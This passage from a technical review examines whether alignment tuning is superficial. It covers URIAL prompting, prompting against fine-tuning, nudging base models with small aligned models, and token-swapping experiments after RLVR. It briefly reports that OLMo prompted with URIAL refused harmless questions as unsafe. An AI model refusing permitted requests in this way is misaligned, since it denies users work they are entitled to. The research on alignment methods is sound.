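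The original experiments left open how much of URIAL's advantage over plain examples was due to style. In *RIDE*, Hua, Qu and colleagues (2025) came closer to isolating the effect of style. They had GPT-4o rewrite the answers in 20 question-and-answer pairs, then measured how much each version, used as an example, improved a base model's scores over a prompt with no example. The original answers added 0.18 points on average across six aspects. Longer, friendlier answers with an introduction, steps and a summary added 1.02, and a friendly tone alone added 0.54. Style clearly matters to the judge, but a longer answer can also contain more information, so the full gain of 0.84 over the original answers is not due to style alone.

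### Attempts to close the gap

URIAL's examples each stop after one answer, which may explain its poor second turns. Zhao and colleagues had GPT-4o write a second turn for each example. The second-turn score rose from 5.31 to 6.44 on Llama-3.1-8B, but only from 5.55 to 5.68 on Mistral-7B-v0.2, the same as the base model scored with no prompt. Another version kept URIAL's original single-turn examples and added three two-turn conversations under a separate heading. It scored higher on the second turn, with 6.71 on Llama and 6.31 on Mistral. These scores were still about a point below those of the aligned versions, and adding six conversations did no better than adding three.

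The researchers also added many more single-turn examples, up to about 50 for Mistral and 250 for Llama, drawn at random from SkillMix, a set of 4,000 questions and answers generated by GPT-4-Turbo. First-turn scores improved until there were somewhere between 10 and 30 examples, then levelled off. Second-turn scores kept falling and ended below those of the base models without examples.

Lin and colleagues had found that eight examples worked no better than three, but the quality of the added examples seems to matter. URIAL's hand-written examples are good but not exceptional, since three random SkillMix examples matched them on Mistral and beat them on Llama. Three from an older dataset, Evol-Instruct, did worse.

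Choosing examples carefully helped more than adding many of them. Zhao and colleagues tried each of 100 SkillMix examples as a fourth example, kept the one with the best MT-Bench score, and repeated the search for a fifth and a sixth. On Llama-3.1-8B, the first-turn score rose from 6.95 to 7.61 with the fourth example and to 7.81 with all six. The aligned version scored 8.27. On Mistral-7B-v0.2, the fourth example raised the score from 7.00 to 7.52, and the fifth and sixth did not raise it further.

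These gains are partly an artefact, because the search chose examples by their results on the test questions. On AlpacaEval 2.0, Mistral's win rate fell from 8.2% to 7.5% with the fourth example and ended at 8.6% with six. Examples selected for Mistral also gave mixed results on other base models. The researchers suggest that the best examples differ from model to model, which could be one reason URIAL does badly on models released after its prompt was written.

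Zhao and colleagues also tested URIAL on an aligned model, which the original paper did not do. The first-turn score of Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 fell from 7.92 to 7.58, and its second-turn score fell from 7.18 to 6.48. The original paper therefore probably did not disadvantage the aligned models much by testing them without URIAL's examples.

### Prompting compared with fine-tuning

The official aligned models had far more training data than any prompt could hold. For a fairer comparison, Zhao and colleagues used examples from SkillMix for both prompting and SFT, with training sets that ranged from 3 examples to 4,000. On Mistral-7B-v0.2, the two methods scored nearly the same on the first turn with up to 50 examples, and SFT scored higher with more. On Llama-3.1-8B, prompting scored higher with 3 to 30 examples, and SFT needed at least 2,000 to match prompting's best score.

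Second-turn answers improved as the SFT training set grew, even though SkillMix contains only single exchanges, but prompting made them worse. Zhao and colleagues conclude that a prompted model copies the style of its examples too closely, and that a fine-tuned model generalises better to conversations.

That advantage may depend on the data and the training method. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-70B on about 56,000 examples from Alpaca, an instruction dataset, using a technique that trains only a small set of added weights. The resulting model scored 6.64 on the first turn but 3.03 on the second, where URIAL scored 4.34.

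SFT also changed the model's predictions more than URIAL did. Zhao and colleagues measured the KL divergence from Mistral-7B-v0.2 at each token of 25 SkillMix answers. With URIAL, the divergence was large for the first few tokens and then fell to almost zero. After SFT, it stayed higher on average and never settled at zero, even with three training examples, and it grew with more. Two methods that give similar first answers can therefore change the model's token distributions by quite different amounts.

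Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Take Off the Training Wheels! Progressive In-Context Learning for Effective Alignment*, found the same early concentration when they compared Llama-2-7b with and without examples. Their method keeps the examples in the prompt for the first ten tokens of an answer, then removes them and steers the model with internal values saved from the earlier stage. The method was up to 5.45 times as fast as ordinary prompting and scored higher. So the examples in an ordinary prompt have most of their effect near the start of the answer.

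### Base models that have seen assistant-like text

The MT-Bench scores are now mainly of historical interest. The newest base model tested, Llama-3.1-8B, dates from July 2024, and Liu and colleagues still used Llama-2 and Mistral-7B-v0.1 in 2025. Rerunning URIAL on newer models would show less clearly what pre-training contributes, because a recent base model may have learned from assistant-like text before any alignment tuning.

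Such text can get into pre-training data by accident, since the web now contains many chatbot answers, or by design. Alibaba says it mixed instruction data into the pre-training of its Qwen2 models to make them better at following instructions. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) warns that for base models such as Llama and Mistral, training on other models' outputs "cannot be excluded". It treats OpenAI's older davinci-002 as a cleaner case, comparing it to steel made before nuclear testing, which is free of radioactive contamination.

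Base models differ in how much they resemble assistants. In a few sample answers in *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* (2026), Qwen3 base models wrote orderly numbered lists and kept to a role, while Llama-3 base models often repeated definitions or echoed the prompt. The paper calls Qwen3 more "alignment-ready", but one cannot tell from the samples whether instruction data is the cause.

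*Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) reports that Qwen3-1.7B-Base produced gibberish when prompted in the official chat format, and attributes this to special markers in the format that the base model could not interpret. This is only an apparent counterexample, because a model can fail on those markers and still have read plenty of questions and answers in plain text. URIAL's headings are ordinary text, so they would not cause this particular problem.

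Contamination is a weaker objection to the original result on Llama-2-70B. Meta gives September 2022 as the cutoff for Llama-2's pre-training data, two months before the release of ChatGPT, so ChatGPT's answers cannot explain why URIAL worked on Llama-2. Lin and colleagues state that none of their base models had been tuned on instruction data, but the pre-training data could still have included some, and Mistral's pre-training data is harder to check.

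Contamination of pre-training data with assistant-like text could help explain why Mistral-7B-v0.2 answered so well without any examples. Testing that would require two base models that differ only in whether their pre-training data included such text. Contamination does not explain why URIAL fell further behind on newer models, since it should have made prompting easier.

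## Whether a change to few tokens is a small change

Lin and colleagues argued that alignment tuning looked superficial because Llama-2-7b and its chat version agreed on 77.7% of tokens and under 8% of positions shifted. But a language model continues from its own earlier words, so one different word can alter everything after it. How much an answer changes therefore depends on the effect of the differing tokens as well as their number.

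### How disagreements add up

Suppose a base model under greedy decoding had a 77.7% chance of matching the chat model at each position, independently of the others. It would match ten tokens in a row about 8% of the time (0.777¹⁰), and the first difference would come after three or four tokens on average. In practice, matches are not independent. They are more common inside words and late in an answer, and less common at the start, so the real chance of matching the first ten tokens is probably below 8%, and the chance for ten tokens near the end is higher. After the first mismatch, the base model is continuing a different text, so the 77.7% figure no longer applies.

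The base model is very unlikely to reproduce the aligned model's answer even with random sampling. A shifted token ranks fourth or lower in the base model's distribution. At least three other tokens are as probable or more so, which limits its probability to 25%. A 300-token answer with 7.8% of its positions shifted has about 23 such tokens. The probability that the base model picks all of them is at most 0.25²³, or roughly one in 70 trillion. This bound doesn't assume that the picks are independent.

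Two good answers may share almost no sentences, so these differences don't show that the base model's answer is worse. Finding out whether the differing tokens matter requires changing them and scoring the result.

### Nudging a base model with a few words

Fei, Razeghi and Singh (2024), in *Nudging*, let a small aligned model supply some of the words in a large base model's answer. They first repeated the token comparison on newer models and found that the base model's top token tends to have a low probability where alignment tuning makes a difference. In one comparison, that probability was below 50% at only 11% of positions, but these included more than 80% of the shifted ones. Small and large aligned models also tended to give high probability to similar tokens at shifted positions. On just-eval-instruct, the token chosen by Llama-2-70b-chat was among the top three of Llama-2-7b-chat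 at about 70% of these positions, though the figure for the OLMo family was only 47%.

The method therefore has the base model generate text until the probability of its top token falls below a threshold (0.4 for Llama-2, 0.3 for the other families). The small aligned model then adds one word, and the base model resumes. The small model also determines when the answer ends. It usually contributes about 10% of the tokens.

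The table gives average accuracy, in percent, on 11 tests of mathematics, reasoning and general knowledge.

| Family (large and small model) | Large base model | Small aligned model | Large base model, nudged | Large aligned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 (70b, 7b) | 33.8 | 42.5 | 57.9 | 56.7 |
| Gemma-2 (27b, 2b) | 12.4 | 55.7 | 70.3 | 74.4 |
| OLMo (7b, 1b) | 28.9 | 31.3 | 40.8 | 39.2 |

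In every family, the base model and nudging model together did much better than either alone. Using a larger base model helped a lot, while using a larger nudging model helped little. We would expect this if ability comes from pre-training and tuning mostly brings it out.

Part of the gain surely comes from simply getting the base model to respond. Gemma-2-27b scored 12.4% by itself, far below an aligned model less than a tenth of its size, and a lack of knowledge can hardly explain a gap that large. Supporters of the superficial alignment hypothesis would readily accept this explanation.

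One of the worked examples is harder to classify. Asked how many of 43 children failed to make a basketball team that called back 26, Llama-2-70b immediately answered 21. When the small model supplied "Sure, I'd" at the start and "So, let's" a little later, Llama-2-70b worked through the steps and reached 17. Those tokens are stylistic by the 2023 definition because they carry hardly any information, but adding them changed the answer from wrong to right.

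Fei and colleagues tried the URIAL prompt on the same base models. On just-eval-instruct, the two methods scored nearly the same, with Llama-2 averaging 4.39 over five aspects with URIAL and 4.24 with nudging. On the 11 tests, nudging was ahead by between 10 and 25 points. With URIAL, OLMo refused harmless questions as unsafe and so scored zero on a test about coin flips. A fixed prompt seems to be enough for everyday requests, while harder tasks benefit from help at particular points in the answer.

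### What a nudge does to the distribution

*LLM Probability Concentration* (2025) repeats the nudging experiment on just-eval-instruct and on MMLU, an exam-style test of general knowledge, with Llama-3-70B as the base model and Llama-3-8B-Instruct as the helper. The same work is a chapter of Yang's University of Chicago dissertation, *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026). The experiment measures the branching factor, the exponential of the average entropy per token. This is roughly the number of next tokens that remain plausible at each step, and it equals 1 when the model is certain.

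On just-eval-instruct, most nudges came early in the answer. Yang concludes that a few stylistic tokens can steer a base model into the narrow distributions typical of aligned models. The experiment supports the mechanism behind nudging but not the accuracy figures, because it did not score the answers.

Another experiment in the dissertation weakens the conclusion somewhat. The branching factor also falls in base models as an answer gets longer, even when the task is to write random strings. When Yang replaced the start of a text with random tokens, the factor rose sharply and then generally fell again, in both base and aligned models. Some of the narrowing after a nudge would therefore have happened without the nudge.

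Zhao and colleagues found that aligned models tolerate random sampling better than base models. Base rank mostly doesn't capture this difference, and Yang measured how large it can be. On the science and mathematics part of MMLU, with worked examples in the prompt, Llama-3-70B scored 78.0% and its aligned version 78.5% under cautious sampling. With unrestricted sampling at temperature 1, the base model dropped to 63.5% and the aligned one only to 75.9%.

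### Swapping tokens between a base model and a reasoning model

The most direct test so far concerns RLVR, in which the model writes many answers to a problem, a program checks them, and training makes the tokens of successful answers more probable. *Sparse but Critical* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2026), from Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team and several universities, compared the base model Qwen2.5-32B with two versions of it after RLVR. One was trained with DAPO, which leaves the model fairly free to move away from its starting point. The other, SimpleRL, was trained with GRPO under tighter limits.

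They measured the difference at each position with the Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence, a symmetric relative of the KL divergence. For two distributions P and Q with the average M = ½(P + Q), it is

JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M).

The Jensen-Shannon divergence runs from 0, when P and Q are identical, to log 2 (about 0.69), when they have no token in common. As in the 2023 study, both models received the text written by the trained model.

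On answers to AIME 2024, a hard mathematics competition for school students, the divergence was close to zero at more than 83% of positions for DAPO and more than 98% for SimpleRL. It was highest at the start of an answer and rose a little again at the end. These percentages slightly overstate the agreement, because the team computed the divergence only over the most probable tokens that together make up 70% of the probability. Two models that are both fairly sure of the same word therefore count as identical. The pattern was much the same in a check that used estimates of the full distributions.

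Near-zero differences could still matter if there are enough of them. For whole answers, the KL divergence is the sum of the expected divergences at each position:

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σₜ E[ KL( P(· | *x*₍<ₜ₎) ‖ Q(· | *x*₍<ₜ₎) ) ],

where *x*₍<ₜ₎ is the text before position *t* and the expectation is over texts from P. Thousands of tiny terms can add up to a large total. Meng and colleagues got around this problem by intervening:

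1. The base model writes the answer, and at every position the program computes the JS divergence between the two models.
2. Where the divergence exceeds a threshold (0.03 for SimpleRL on AIME 2024), the trained model supplies the next token.
3. The base model continues from there.

They also ran the experiment in reverse, with the trained model writing and the base model supplying tokens at the divergent positions. The table includes only swaps that changed the token. Accuracy is the average over 32 answers to each problem.

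| Test | Main writer | Tokens from | Tokens changed | Changed per answer | Accuracy without swaps | Accuracy with swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Base | SimpleRL | 3.86% | 38 | 8.2% | over 25% |
| AIME 2024 | SimpleRL | Base | 5% | 29 | 25.5% | under 8.3% |
| AIME 2024 | Base | DAPO | 7.8% | 280 | 8.2% | over 44% |
| AIME 2024 | DAPO | Base | 10.1% | 173 | 44.8% | under 8.5% |
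| AIME 2025 | Base | SimpleRL | 1.53% | 13 | 5.3% | over 14% |
| AIME 2025 | SimpleRL | Base | 4.73% | 31 | 12.7% | under 4% |
| AIME 2025 | Base | DAPO | 6.47% | 230 | about 5% | over 33% |
| AIME 2025 | DAPO | Base | 9.89% | 181 | 32% | under 4.5% |

Changing a few dozen tokens was enough to give the base model all of SimpleRL's advantage, or to remove that advantage. On AIME 2025, the base model with 13 changed tokens per answer did slightly better than SimpleRL. The remaining small differences evidently contribute little to accuracy.

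Accuracy rose and fell gradually with the number of swaps, so no single word was decisive. Most of the base model's replacements made sense in context, and a human reader would often find them interchangeable with the originals, but they led to mistakes later in the solution. Ordinary function words and reasoning terms were common where the models diverged, while numerals and operators dominated where they agreed. "The" was among the most frequent tokens at divergent positions, although the models agreed on it in most of its occurrences. A list of frequent shifted tokens, which was the main evidence for "mostly stylistic" in 2023, therefore can't show which occurrences mattered.

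The percentages understate what the trained model contributed. On AIME 2024, SimpleRL supplied 7.58% of the tokens, and about half of these were the same as the base model's, but the program used SimpleRL at every position to decide where to intervene. The AIME tests are also small, with 30 problems each. However, the effects are large, appear in both directions, and come from two tests and two trained models.

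### What each side can claim

Supporters of the superficial alignment hypothesis can point out that RLVR mostly selected among continuations the base model could already have produced. At positions with a divergence above 0.1, the trained model's most likely token was among the base model's top three in over 80% of cases for DAPO and over 90% for SimpleRL. In about 30% of cases, it was already the base model's most likely token, and only its probability had changed. Even under DAPO, only about 5% of these tokens had a probability below 1% in the base model.

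Sceptics can reply that solving a competition problem is mostly a matter of selecting the right continuation. A model that could write a correct solution but does so only 8% of the time differs in an important way from one that succeeds 44% of the time, and "change of format" is a poor description of that difference. Meng and colleagues warn that the rare cases where training promotes an unlikely token may matter for the improvement, since the stronger model, DAPO, has more of them.

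The top-three result also shows a flaw in the 2023 categories, which count a token as unshifted or marginal if the base model ranked it in its top three. Most of the divergent positions in this experiment would therefore not have counted as shifted, even though using the trained model's tokens at such positions more than doubled the base model's accuracy on both tests. Safety training similarly depends on a few positions, since much of its effect lies in an answer's first tokens, where the model begins either to refuse or to comply.

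RLVR differs from the SFT and RLHF used to train Llama-2-chat, so the swaps don't prove that the token shifts found in that model in 2023 were more than stylistic. But they do show that a low count of shifted tokens isn't enough to conclude that the shifts were only stylistic.

How sparse the change is depends partly on the training method, whatever the model learns from it. Meng and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on 42,000 examples from a collection of DeepSeek-R1's answers and measured the divergence again. After this SFT, the divergence was high at more positions than after RLVR and was raised throughout the answer, and more of the new tokens came from outside the base model's top three. The weights also changed more. In a comparison with equal amounts of data and equal numbers of steps, their relative change was 0.00347 after SFT and 0.00143 after RLVR. This is probably because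 SFT trains the model to imitate text from elsewhere, while RLVR reinforces text the model wrote itself.

### Few shifted tokens where the model learned content

Researchers have since applied the 2023 categories to training meant to add knowledge. In *ADEPT*, Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2025) continued pre-training Qwen3 and Llama-3 base models on mathematical or medical text. Their method copies the few layers least important to general ability and trains only the copies, with smaller updates to the parts most important to general ability.

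Only 1.24% of tokens shifted after the mathematical training and 2.18% after the medical training, well below the 5–8% that Lin and colleagues reported for alignment tuning. Yet the shifted tokens were largely subject terms, such as "theorem" and "equation" in mathematics and "diagnosis", "prescription" and "therapy" in medicine. The smallest model's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from 57.6% to 70.5%.

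Ordinary continued pre-training, which updates all the weights, shifted more tokens in medicine (5.61%) than ADEPT did, but it scored lower on all three medical tests with all four base models. This suggests that the share of shifted tokens does not measure how much a model has learned.

These figures count against reading a low share of shifted tokens as a sign of superficial change. According to the hypothesis, pre-training supplies knowledge and tuning supplies only format, yet here more pre-training shifted fewer tokens than tuning did. The evidence about which words shifted is again only a display of frequent tokens, but the small share doesn't depend on that evidence.

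### Defining superficial by the length of a program

If a count of tokens is a poor measure of how superficial a change is, a better one would be how much information the change requires. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* takes this approach, defining the complexity of a task as the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score on it. The hypothesis then becomes the claim that access to a pre-trained model makes this program much shorter.

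URIAL fits the definition. Its prompt is about four kilobytes of text, and it was enough for a suitable base model to score highly on just-eval-instruct. So the base model needed only a small addition to answer single everyday questions well, at least by that test's standards.

Token swapping is a different matter, although it can seem to need even less information. Choosing one of three candidates takes at most log₂ 3 bits, or about 1.6. If all of SimpleRL's 38 replacements in an answer came from the base model's top three, the choices would take about 60 bits. Recording their positions in an answer of about 1,000 tokens would take a few hundred more, for a total of roughly 40 bytes.

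But those 40 bytes differ for every problem, and nobody knows them in advance. A program that solves new problems has to work them out, and in the experiment it did so by running a second model with 32 billion parameters. Nudging also needs a second model, Llama-2-7b-chat, which takes up about 13 gigabytes at the usual precision. These sizes are only upper limits on the program's length, and shorter programs may well exist. The swaps show that the corrections to a single answer are short, which is much weaker than showing that the rule for finding them is short.
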